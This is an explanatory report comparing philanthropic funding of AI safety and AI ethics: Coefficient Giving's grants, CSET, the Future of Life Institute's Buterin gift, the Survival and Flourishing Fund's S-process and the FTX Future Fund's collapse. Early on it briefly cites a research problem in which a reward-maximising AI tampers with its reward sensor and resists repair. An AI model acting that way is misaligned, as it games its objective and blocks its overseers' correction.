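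On importance, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%. These figures are the top and bottom rows of the table above, and choosing one over the other reverses the ranking. He did not rely on a calculation like the one in the table, but judged that the stakes were higher than in any US policy cause the organisation had considered, by more than enough to offset having only a one in ten chance that the work would matter within 20 years. He worried that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse the technology, or that a system might cause an accident by pursuing a goal its makers had specified badly.

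On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working on these risks, most of them connected to effective altruism. The only other large private funder he knew of was Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability, since it might be impossible to do useful work on a technology that could be more than 100 years away. He changed his mind after talking to researchers about specific problems. One concerns systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward, such as a game score. A capable enough system might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tries to repair it. Programmers can work on preventing this long before such a system exists.

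Karnofsky's staff also sought out AI researchers they did not know well, especially sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and held 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. This is limited evidence that strong scepticism was rare, because a few prominent researchers whom Karnofsky thought likely to be very sceptical declined to talk. He listed the risk of an echo chamber among his reservations.

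The plan had three main parts: technical research on accidents, independent policy analysis, and "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes to train new researchers. Karnofsky thought the training could be valuable even if the early research was not, because more researchers would be ready when they were needed. He was more cautious about policy than the ethics camp, which wanted regulation. He believed that regulating AI in 2016 would probably do no good and might do harm, and he worried that advocates paid to study misuse would have a reason to exaggerate it.

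The programme also made some large early grants, including $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Its best-documented training grant, made in 2019, was only $250,000. It went to a side project by students connected to Stanford that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). The first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 MATS was running several groups a year of about 100 scholars each, and it reported that more than 80% of its former scholars worked full-time on AI safety and security. These figures come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which the chief executive, Alexander Berger, also disclosed that his wife had recently joined the MATS staff. Few grants of $250,000 lead to an institution of this size, but the employment figure doesn't show how many scholars would have found such jobs without MATS, which accepts only 4–7%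 of applicants and so starts with unusually able people.

### The Georgetown grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The grant averaged $11 million a year, about 14 times what the Ford Foundation was then giving Upturn. Georgetown University's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* describes CSET as the largest centre in the United States for AI and policy.

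Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that if AI kept improving, governments would come under pressure to act, and a poorly informed subsidy or rule could do lasting damage. In Open Philanthropy's view, national security officials worried too much about staying ahead technologically and too little about accidents and arms races. A centre that those officials trusted might change their thinking.

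Open Philanthropy was betting largely on Jason Matheny. He had directed the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, so officials would listen to him, and he shared Open Philanthropy's interest in doing the most good per dollar. Helen Toner, his director of strategy, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy. The grant fitted Open Philanthropy's description of hits-based giving, since it backed a trusted person with an unusual perspective and gave a centre that did not yet exist far more money than any other funder would have offered.

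Open Philanthropy also listed several risks. The advice might be premature because little was known about advanced AI. CSET could provoke early and harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would need to reconsider its support.

Matheny did leave, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support under his successor, Dewey Murdick, another member of the founding team. It had added $8 million in January 2021, and that August it recommended $38.92 million over three years, which brought the total to almost $102 million. Both grants were for general support. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported a slightly larger renewal. Murdick told the newspaper that the original grant was "basically a risk" and that the renewal validated the work.

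By then CSET had published more than 120 reports, but it is harder to say whether it was a hit in Open Philanthropy's sense. The original aim was to make officials more careful about accidents and arms races, which a count of reports doesn't measure. Murdick said the centre was influencing policy but gave the newspaper no example, and a renewal from the same funder is not independent confirmation.

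When it made the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy noted that it still gave less each year for AI than for global health or for scientific research.

### From $168 million to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, gives the totals in the second and fourth columns below. The figures for technical research come from Berger's letter.

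| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Technical AI safety alone | Biosecurity (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Not given | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 the organisation committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. All the AI totals are commitments, not payments. For example, the $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, covers three years. The full-year 2026 figure is a projection made with several months of the year left.

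The largest column covers more than laboratory research. If the organisation counted both series in the same way, $122 million of the 2024 total and $194 million of the 2025 total went to security and field-building. It is less clear whether the totals include policy. According to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, the fund supports governance and policy work alongside technical research and capacity building, but Coefficient Giving's description of the yearly totals does not mention policy. If the totals exclude policy, the organisation's AI giving is larger than they show.

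AI giving grew faster in 2026 than the organisation had expected. In March, Berger warned that it might not rise much that year because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use funding later. Six months later, it was on course to nearly triple.

Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for hurrying. First, its staff had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Berger had long doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues believed, and had expected progress to slow each year until it repeatedly failed to. He acknowledged that extending a trend in this way is also how bubbles form. Second, the organisation expected AI fortunes to bring new donors into the field, and wanted recipients to be large enough by then to use the money well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection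 of about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, which depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

Coefficient Giving cut back its procedures to spend faster. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to approve $10 million for him to start an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on making AI systems do what their makers intend. That is almost three times the original Georgetown grant. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

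These grants fit the hits-based approach, but they are harder to justify by neglectedness. In 2016 Karnofsky could point to an almost empty field. By 2026 his successors were adding more than $1 billion to a field that their own organisation had done much to fill, and they expected billions more from others. Their case no longer rests on being first, but they can justify the grants by the greater weight they now put on importance, or by pointing to safety work that still has no funder.

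### A new name and a search for founders

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the new name marked a change from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to serving several major donors, and the organization had given more than $4 billion since 2014. It now offers free advice to anyone planning to give away a large sum.

Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that the organisation directed in 2025. They include Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, who is married to Google's co-founder Larry Page. Forbes India reports that these outside donors helped start two funds, one to reduce lead poisoning and one to promote economic growth. Neither concerns AI, so Moskovitz and Tuna probably still provide most of the AI money. They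 can afford to continue, since Forbes India estimated that Moskovitz had $11 billion in late 2025 and that Good Ventures held about $10 billion more.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's staff argue that AI needs institutions like aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. They are recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days. They particularly want employees of the leading AI companies to apply, because they think these people could often do more good by starting their own projects.

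The foundations behind Data & Society and DAIR mostly waited for a scholar to bring them a plan. With Tailwind, a funder decides that an institution should exist and then looks for someone to run it. This may fill gaps sooner, but it gives the funder more say over what the field works on. In March, Berger had warned his staff against thinking they had all the answers and treating grant recipients "almost like subcontractors".

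### Harms that are certain and unevenly shared

The main objection to choosing causes by expected value is that it undervalues harms that are certain and fall mostly on a few groups. Expected value adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Suppose a faulty risk score keeps 1,000 people in jail who should have gone home. The total is the same whether the 1,000 come from every part of society or are nearly all Black. For Upturn or the Algorithmic Justice League, that difference is central, because the second case adds to an existing injustice. A harm to 1,000 people will also look small beside a possible harm to a billion, even if the first is in the court records and the second is a guess.

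Karnofsky's 2016 post shows how this worked in practice. Besides misuse and accidents, he considered the risk that automation would put people out of work and worsen inequality. He was "tentatively less likely" to focus on it because it would probably develop gradually, giving society time to respond, was unlikely to become a global catastrophe, and was getting somewhat more attention from others. Although he was writing about job loss, the first two reasons also apply to biased software. The argument about time is the weakest of the three, because society responds to a gradual harm only if someone documents it and presses for change, and in 2016 the organisations doing that for algorithms were small and new.

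Coefficient Giving replies that neglected causes often concern people without money or influence, whom other donors overlook. Lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year but received only $10–15 million in annual philanthropy before 2024. The organisation also divides its money among several worldviews, so that one set of moral assumptions does not decide everything. The record supports this, since Tuna and Moskovitz have given more to global health than to any other cause, including $308 million to the Malaria Consortium, and Open Philanthropy also had a programme on criminal justice reform in the United States.

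The reply is a convincing defence of the whole portfolio, but it is weaker on people whom AI systems already harm in rich countries. Their cause is too small to compete with catastrophe in the AI programme, and too expensive per person to compete with malaria in the health programme. According to Forbes India, each dollar the health programme spends must do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. A lawsuit against a biased hiring tool would struggle to meet that standard. Dividing the money among worldviews helps such a cause only if one of them counts unfairness as a harm in its own right.

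## Single fortunes and regranting: Musk, Tallinn, Buterin and FTX

Coefficient Giving employs specialists who compare causes and publish their reasons. The other big donors to AI safety were individuals with small staffs or none, and they relied on other people to choose the recipients. Elon Musk left the choice to a review panel, Vitalik Buterin to a nonprofit's board, and Jaan Tallinn to a changing group of advisers. Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX gave more than 100 people their own budgets for grants. These arrangements could move money quickly, but recipients depended on one donor's fortune, and two of the four fortunes were in cryptocurrency.

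### Musk and the first grant competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, founded the year before, held a conference on the future of AI. Many leading researchers signed an open letter asking for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Musk, who had attended, then promised $10 million for such work and said he agreed with the signatories, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised.

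Applicants submitted short initial proposals by 1 March, and the strongest wrote full proposals by mid-May. In July the institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and awarded them about $7 million in total, part of it from Open Philanthropy. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. A second competition in 2018 awarded about $2 million more.

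*Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), the institute's notice, calls the gift a pledge, and the payments took years. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* list only $2.1 million in contributions from all donors for 2015, and $10.4 million for 2015 to 2018. If that total included all of Musk's $10 million, the other donors together would have given about $400,000 in four years, which is hard to believe because Open Philanthropy was also paying for the competition. Some of Musk's money may have gone straight to researchers, for example through a donor-advised fund, or arrived after 2018.

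### Buterin's dog coins

In May 2021 Buterin gave the institute Shiba Inu cryptocurrency coins that he had apparently received as a gift only days earlier. They were worth $665 million, according to a press report that a blog reposted as *ai apocalypse* (2024). The institute had started the year with $2.4 million.

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* confirms that Buterin made a "major unconditional contribution" in 2021 and that part of it serves as an endowment, but gives no figure. The institute's tax return lists $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, nearly all of which must have been Buterin's.

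The institute could not turn the coins into that much cash, because selling a large holding of a volatile coin pushes its price down. The return records a loss of $123.6 million on assets sold that year. If the whole loss came from Buterin's coins, they sold for about $540 million. The institute lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, a bad year for most markets.

The table combines the institute's tax returns with its financial statements. Spending includes grants to other organisations.

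| Year | Contributions | Spending | Losses on sales and investments | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | None | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $123.6 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $150.8 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | None | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | None | $5.1 million |
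| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | None | $4.3 million |

The Future of Life Institute's accounts for 2022 list $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations, which looks like almost everything it had, but the institute used $162.6 million of that to set up the Lightcone Foundation, a grant-making body in Nevada. (Lightcone Infrastructure, a Californian nonprofit that Tallinn supports, is a separate organisation.) According to the 2022 tax return reproduced by Siviq, the foundation's four directors were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, all of whom held positions at the institute. The return counts one of the four as independent.

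The foundation gave away $10 million in its first year, all of it to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an arrangement that hides the final recipients. The foundation ended 2022 with $147.7 million.

The rest of the 2022 money is harder to trace. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a commercial listing of grants from tax data, includes $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation, another related organisation. Its dates are wrong, since it puts the founding grant to Lightcone in 2025. The listed grants for all years total about $220 million, so more than $150 million of the 2022 total has no named recipient there.

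Since 2022 the money has been coming back to the institute. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to the institute of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, which match its income for 2023 and 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* shows that the foundation gave another $45.2 million in 2025. The auditors note that one donor supplied 99% of the institute's revenue that year, and only the Lightcone Foundation gave enough to be that donor. An earlier version of Future of Life Institute's *Finances* put income from individual and new donors at $85,000 for 2024.

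A dollar that left the institute for the Lightcone Foundation in 2022, returned in 2025 and then went to a university would appear in tax data as three grants. Anyone adding up AI safety grants from such data has to remove the first two. The institute's spending on its own work and its grants to others are a better guide to what the gift has paid for so far, and together came to about $80 million from 2023 to 2025.

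The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities. It spent another $5.8 million on media and outreach, $5 million on staff, and most of the rest on contractors, professional fees and travel. The earlier grants on Kindora's list include $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effect on global risk. Others have little to do with AI, including about $620,000 for research on the consequences of nuclear war and $1.1 million to start a biodiversity conservation project. The institute's total giving is therefore somewhat larger than its giving to AI safety.

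Buterin has no role in the institute's decisions, according to its finances page. He gave everything at once and without conditions, so he also cannot threaten to stop giving. But no outside funder reviews the institute's work before paying for another year, which leaves that judgement to a small board. Tallinn has donated to the institute and has sat on its board since it was founded. The institute says he takes part as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

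The same boom in cryptocurrency paid for other safety work. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Buterin gave it about $4 million. MIRI still accepts gifts from individuals but refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Musk's SpaceXAI as one of them.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides Tallinn's money

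Tallinn makes most of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019. The fund recruits a new group of "recommenders" for each round instead of having programme officers who cover a subject for years. It uses a procedure called the S-process, short for simulation process, to turn the recommenders' opinions into grant amounts.

Recommenders first read the applications and estimate how much good each applicant could do with different amounts of money. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. A small group that needs one more salary might get a high value for the first dollar and a curve that soon drops to zero.

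The recommenders then meet, argue and revise their curves. Meanwhile the funder draws his own curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct the next dollar. The software combines the two sets by simulating the distribution of the money in small amounts. At each step, the recommender with the highest remaining value on the funder's curves gives the next amount to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's own curves. The funder then reviews the result and can change it.

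Suppose two applicants, a research lab and a policy group, are competing for $400,000. The recommenders, Ana and Ben, have scored each successive $100,000 like this:

| | Ana: lab | Ana: policy group | Ben: lab | Ben: policy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Second $100,000 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Third $100,000 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The funder trusts them equally, so they take turns, and Ana goes first.

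1. Ana gives $100,000 to the lab, which she scores at 10.
2. Ben likes the lab slightly better than the policy group, but the lab already has its first $100,000. Its second is worth only 4 to him, so he chooses the policy group's first, at 8.
3. Ana gives the lab its second $100,000, at 8.
4. Ben gives the policy group its second $100,000, at 6.

The lab and the policy group end up with $200,000 each, even though Ana thinks the policy group is worthless. A committee that averaged the two sets of scores would have given the lab $300,000 and the policy group $100,000. If the funder trusted Ana more and gave her three of the four turns, the lab would also get $300,000. He could then give the policy group another $50,000 himself.

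Ana cannot gain influence by doubling all her scores, because the software only uses them to rank her own choices. Tactical scoring can still help, though. If Ben had gone first, he would have given the lab its first $100,000, Ana would have given it the second and third, and the policy group would have received only $100,000. Ben therefore does better by scoring the lab low and leaving it to Ana. The real simulation moves in much smaller steps, so the order of turns matters less, but it is still tempting to leave a popular applicant to someone else.

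The fund wants a recommender's enthusiasm for a grant to outweigh the average opinion. In the 2024 round, two recommenders publicly objected to a grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, but the institute was still due to receive $119,000. This approach suits a donor who, like Open Philanthropy, believes in hits-based giving. It also lets one badly mistaken recommender direct a substantial sum, because only the funder has a veto.

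#### The 2024 round

Twelve recommenders took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 S-Process, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Six agreed to be named, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. The other six stayed anonymous, so outsiders could not check whether they had ties to the applicants.

Six recommenders worked on the main track and three on each of two smaller tracks, one for freedom and one for fairness. The fund also added an imaginary recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's, which partly offset the procedure's bias towards enthusiasts.

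| Source of the recommendation | Sum |
|---|---|
| Main track | $11.78 million |
| Freedom track | $3.29 million |
| Fairness track | $2.26 million |
| Average of all recommenders | $1.69 million |

The tracks' allocations often differed. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, received $352,000 from the freedom track, $71,000 from the main track and nothing from the fairness track. The Center for AI Safety received almost all of its $1.15 million from the main track. Nearly all the grants were for general support.

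Because a round takes months and applicants sometimes need money sooner, the fund also offers Speculation Grants. Individuals called speculators make these from their own budgets outside the S-process, according to a copy of the fund's web page kept by Longterm Wiki. The S-process round then takes account of what an applicant has already received. The recommenders settled on $1.62 million for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had already received $1.12 million, so it was owed only the difference. They settled on $32,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University that had already received $480,000. The laboratory kept the larger sum, so the speculator who had backed it in effect overruled the recommenders.

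#### Totals since 2019

The fund had organised about $152 million in gifts and grants by the end of 2025, according to a copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki. The annual totals were $2 million in 2019, $5 million in 2020, $20 million in 2021, $16 million in 2022, $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. These figures cover all the fund's causes and all its ways of giving. The S-process round in the second half of 2024 accounted for just under $20 million of that year's total.

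In 2025 the S-process recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations. Roughly $29 million of this, or 86%, was for work on AI, and about $2.6 million was for biosecurity. The AI figure is an estimate because several of the organisations work on more than one subject; it ranges from $28.2 million for those that work mainly on AI to $30.6 million for all those that do some AI work. Earlier rounds gave more to subjects such as nuclear war, but part of the shift came from many of the fund's earlier recipients moving into AI themselves.

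Other pooled funds make smaller grants. The Long-Term Future Fund takes donations from the public and has received up to half its money from Open Philanthropy. It mostly supports individuals who want to retrain or do a short research project. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

### The FTX Future Fund

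FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he had gone into finance to earn money for effective altruist causes. At the end of February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had been a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism, was an adviser.

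A team of a few people couldn't have reviewed enough applications to spend that much. Besides making its own grants and holding an open call, the fund gave budgets to more than 100 people it trusted, mostly researchers and others active in effective altruism, and asked them to find recipients. Each regranter proposed recipients independently. Staff checked the proposals for problems such as conflicts of interest but did not reassess their merits. The scheme could reach a promising student whom no foundation had heard of, if the student knew a regranter or knew someone who did.

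By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, on subjects from pandemics to forecasting. One estimate puts its AI safety grants at about $20 million from February to June, and another at about $32 million from February to August. Both could be right if the fund added about $12 million over the summer. These estimates count grants the fund had announced, not money it had paid, and some recipients probably never got the full amount. The larger estimate is still twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes in the whole of 2022.

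The biggest AI commitment on the list was $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, was to receive $1.5 million for theoretical work on making AI pursue its designers' goals. Smaller commitments included $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning safety and $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people.

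In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not pay them. On 10 November MacAskill and the Future Fund's whole team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for using customers' money as his own. The scandal damaged effective altruism's reputation. FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic became one of the bankruptcy estate's most valuable assets.

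#### What grantees lost

The bankruptcy estate had to recover as much as possible for FTX's customers. American law lets an estate reclaim some payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, in this case since mid-August 2022. An estate can also seek to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. In December the estate invited recipients to return money voluntarily and warned that passing it on to another charity would not protect them.

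Suppose the Future Fund had committed $1 million over two years to a small research group and paid half in June, with the rest due the following year. By November the group had spent $200,000 on salaries and had $300,000 left in the bank. When FTX collapsed, the group lost the second payment, and the estate might demand all of the first one back. The group could then owe $200,000 more than it had. A prudent director would have stopped hiring and left the $300,000 untouched until a lawyer said it could be spent.

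FTX's grantees made different choices. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, announced within weeks of FTX's collapse that it would return its $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of several effective altruist organisations, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX's entities in 2022. In October 2023, almost a year after the collapse, the estate asked the bankruptcy court for power to examine the Center for AI Safety's records of $6.5 million in payments from FTX. Recipients could still be unsure whether they would keep money they had budgeted for and perhaps already spent.

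Other funders covered some of the loss. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose FTX grants had fallen through, but it judged them by its own standards and did not promise to replace every grant. Giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $33 million in 2023, and some of that increase may have gone to groups that had lost FTX funding. Many of the groups that survived did so with money from Moskovitz and Tuna or from Tallinn.

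## Comparing the sums: what "more money" means

AI safety now receives several times as much philanthropic money as AI ethics. The size of the gap depends on four choices about how to count the money, and for the early years those choices also determine which field comes out ahead.

- Which grants count as ethics and which as safety?
- Should the count use pledges, commitments or payments?
- Should it compare totals, typical grants or the income of single organisations?
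- Should it include what AI companies spend on their own researchers?

Different answers can more than double a total, even for one funder in one year.

### Open Philanthropy in 2024

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, Stephen McAleese tallied AI safety funding from the grants databases of Open Philanthropy and other funders. He counted research on risks from advanced AI and left out work on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation. For 2024 he counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports $168 million for the same year.

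Most of the $104 million gap probably comes from scope, because the larger figure includes security and field-building. Open Philanthropy had separate teams for technical safety, governance and policy, and "capacity building", which meant courses, career advice and mentoring. According to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. McAleese's figure is only about $14 million higher, so he seems to have counted the technical grants and little of the rest.

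Some grants were also not yet public when he counted. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* gives a typical delay of a few months, so a January tally would miss many grants from the autumn. The organisation never publishes some others. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* gives several reasons, including requests for privacy and the risk that opponents of a grantee's political work will use the information to prepare. The second reason could well apply to groups that lobby on AI.

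The database also leaves out most grants that staff recommend to donors other than Good Ventures. Berger put those donors' share at about 15% of the money the organisation raised or directed in 2024. Applying that share to the $168 million gives about $25 million, which is probably too high for AI because the year's biggest project with outside donors was a $104 million fund against lead poisoning. It is unclear whether the $168 million includes outside money.

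Based on the 2025 figures, unpublished grants seem to be the smaller part of the problem. The published grants from the two funds that cover Coefficient Giving's AI work total about $400 million for that year, more than the $351 million it reports. One fund also pays for work on other catastrophic risks, which may explain the excess.

McAleese's total for all safety funders in 2024 was $111 million, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and about $13 million that AI companies gave to outside researchers. The table shows how the total changes with the method.

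| How to count AI safety money in 2024 | Total |
|---|---|
| Charitable funders only, from published grants | $88 million |
| With government grants and companies' outside grants (McAleese's total) | $111 million |
| With Open Philanthropy's own figure in place of McAleese's | $216 million |
| With companies' in-house safety research too, at McAleese's 2023 estimate | $248 million |

Even the last figure is incomplete. McAleese counted only one Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round, worth just under $20 million, but the fund organised about $41 million of giving that year.

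### No equivalent tally for ethics

Nobody appears to have published a comparable tally of ethics funding. The closest is a European survey, the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). The fund, which pools money from foundations to support European civil society groups, asked its grantees about their finances, interviewed 11 foundations and researched others. It didn't produce a total. The grantees reported their income in whatever form they liked, so the answers were hard to compare. Few of the foundations used the words "artificial intelligence" in their programmes, and most described their focus as democracy.

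This makes ethics money harder to find than safety money. Someone searching grant records for "AI safety" will find many of the safety grants, but a grant to study welfare algorithms may be listed under human rights or journalism. Coefficient Giving's databases also go back through each fund's whole history, while Ford's covers only active grants, according to Ford Foundation's *Grants database FAQs*, and drops a grant once the recipient has met all its reporting requirements. A comparison of 2018 grants using these databases would therefore show plenty of safety grants and hardly any from Ford. Ford's tax returns, which few people read, would fill the gap.

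A loose definition of AI ethics can inflate its funding total. *Funding AI for Good* (2025) examined 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements worth about $410 million, from 23 funders including technology companies and government agencies. This is the largest sum in the literature that a reader could mistake for ethics funding. The money was for applying AI to social problems such as climate change, which is neither AI ethics nor AI safety work.

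The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a similar case. It announced 149 AI grants totaling more than $75 million for 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). One went to Digital Green, which uses AI to advise small farmers, and another to Direct Relief, which uses machine learning to forecast medical needs in emergencies.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2023 that donors had committed "hundreds of millions" to ethical AI. Its examples included $30 million from Knight for an institute on ethical technology at Georgetown, and $1.5 million from the Kavli Foundation for each of two centres on the ethics of science, where AI is one subject among several. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to count all, some or none of this money as funding for ethical AI.

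Sorting grants by funder doesn't settle which ones count as safety. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* lists equity, safety, security and accountability together as priorities, and the programme also funds work on AI and national security. The Georgetown centre funded by Open Philanthropy works on national security too. Anyone who classes that subject as safety would have to class some of MacArthur's grants the same way.

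### Pledges on one side, commitments on the other

The largest sums for AI ethics are pledges. In November 2023, ten foundations pledged $200 million (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The money was for civil and workers' rights, but also for national security, global standards and the responsible use of AI in health, climate and education. The Humanity AI coalition later pledged $500 million over five years (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*, 2025). In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10 million through the European AI & Society Fund.

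The biggest safety figures are commitments to named recipients, which are much firmer than pledges. Coefficient Giving reports that more than 99.5% of its conditionally approved grants later received funding. No foundation has published a similar record for its pledges.

Mixing the two kinds of figure can produce opposite answers. Comparing the $200 million pledge with McAleese's $111 million for 2024 would suggest that ethics had nearly twice as much money as safety. Comparing the $8 million that Humanity AI had awarded to named organisations by May 2026 with the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August would suggest that safety had 44 times as much as ethics. The first comparison treats a pledge that covers several subjects and has no stated timetable as one year's ethics spending. The second leaves out the grants that Humanity AI's members make on their own, and it measures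 the pool when it had only just started.

Even two accounts of one recipient's funding can differ. Stan wrote that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in Berkeley, runs on a $36 million grant, while Coefficient Giving says its latest recommendation for Redwood is more than $70 million over two years. The simplest explanation is that $36 million is one year's share, though it could be a separate grant.

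### Grants side by side

Dividing each grant by its length makes the sums easier to compare. The table lists the grants that Ford and MacArthur made to three ethics organisations from 2021 to 2023 alongside grants to three safety organisations. AI for the People, the only new name among the ethics organisations, campaigns against racial bias in technology.

| Recipient | Funder | Approved | Sum | Length | Per year |
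|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethics** | | | | | |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | 2021 | $570,000 | 5 years | $114,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | August 2023 | $1.33 million | 3 years | $443,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | 2023 | $500,000 | 2 years | $250,000 |
| AI for the People | Ford | 2021 | $300,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | 2021 | $200,000 | 2 years | $100,000 |
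| AI for the People | MacArthur | 2023 | $350,000 | 2 years | $175,000 |
| DAIR | Ford | 2021 | $1 million | 2.5 to 3 years (records differ) | $333,000 to $400,000 |
| DAIR | MacArthur | 2021 | $1 million | 2 years | $500,000 |
| DAIR | Ford | August 2023 | $1.10 million | 2 years | $550,000 |
| **Safety** | | | | | |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $5.16 million | Unknown | Unknown |
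| Redwood Research | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2022 | $1.27 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $70 million | 2 years | Over $35 million |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | $68 million | 3 years | $22.7 million |

In 2022 and 2023 the funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics groups was large but not enormous. If the Center for AI Safety's grant lasted two years, it was worth about $2.6 million a year, nearly five times Ford's yearly support for DAIR. The Algorithmic Justice League could have received about $800,000 a year while its three grants overlapped, a large sum by the standards of many safety groups at the time.

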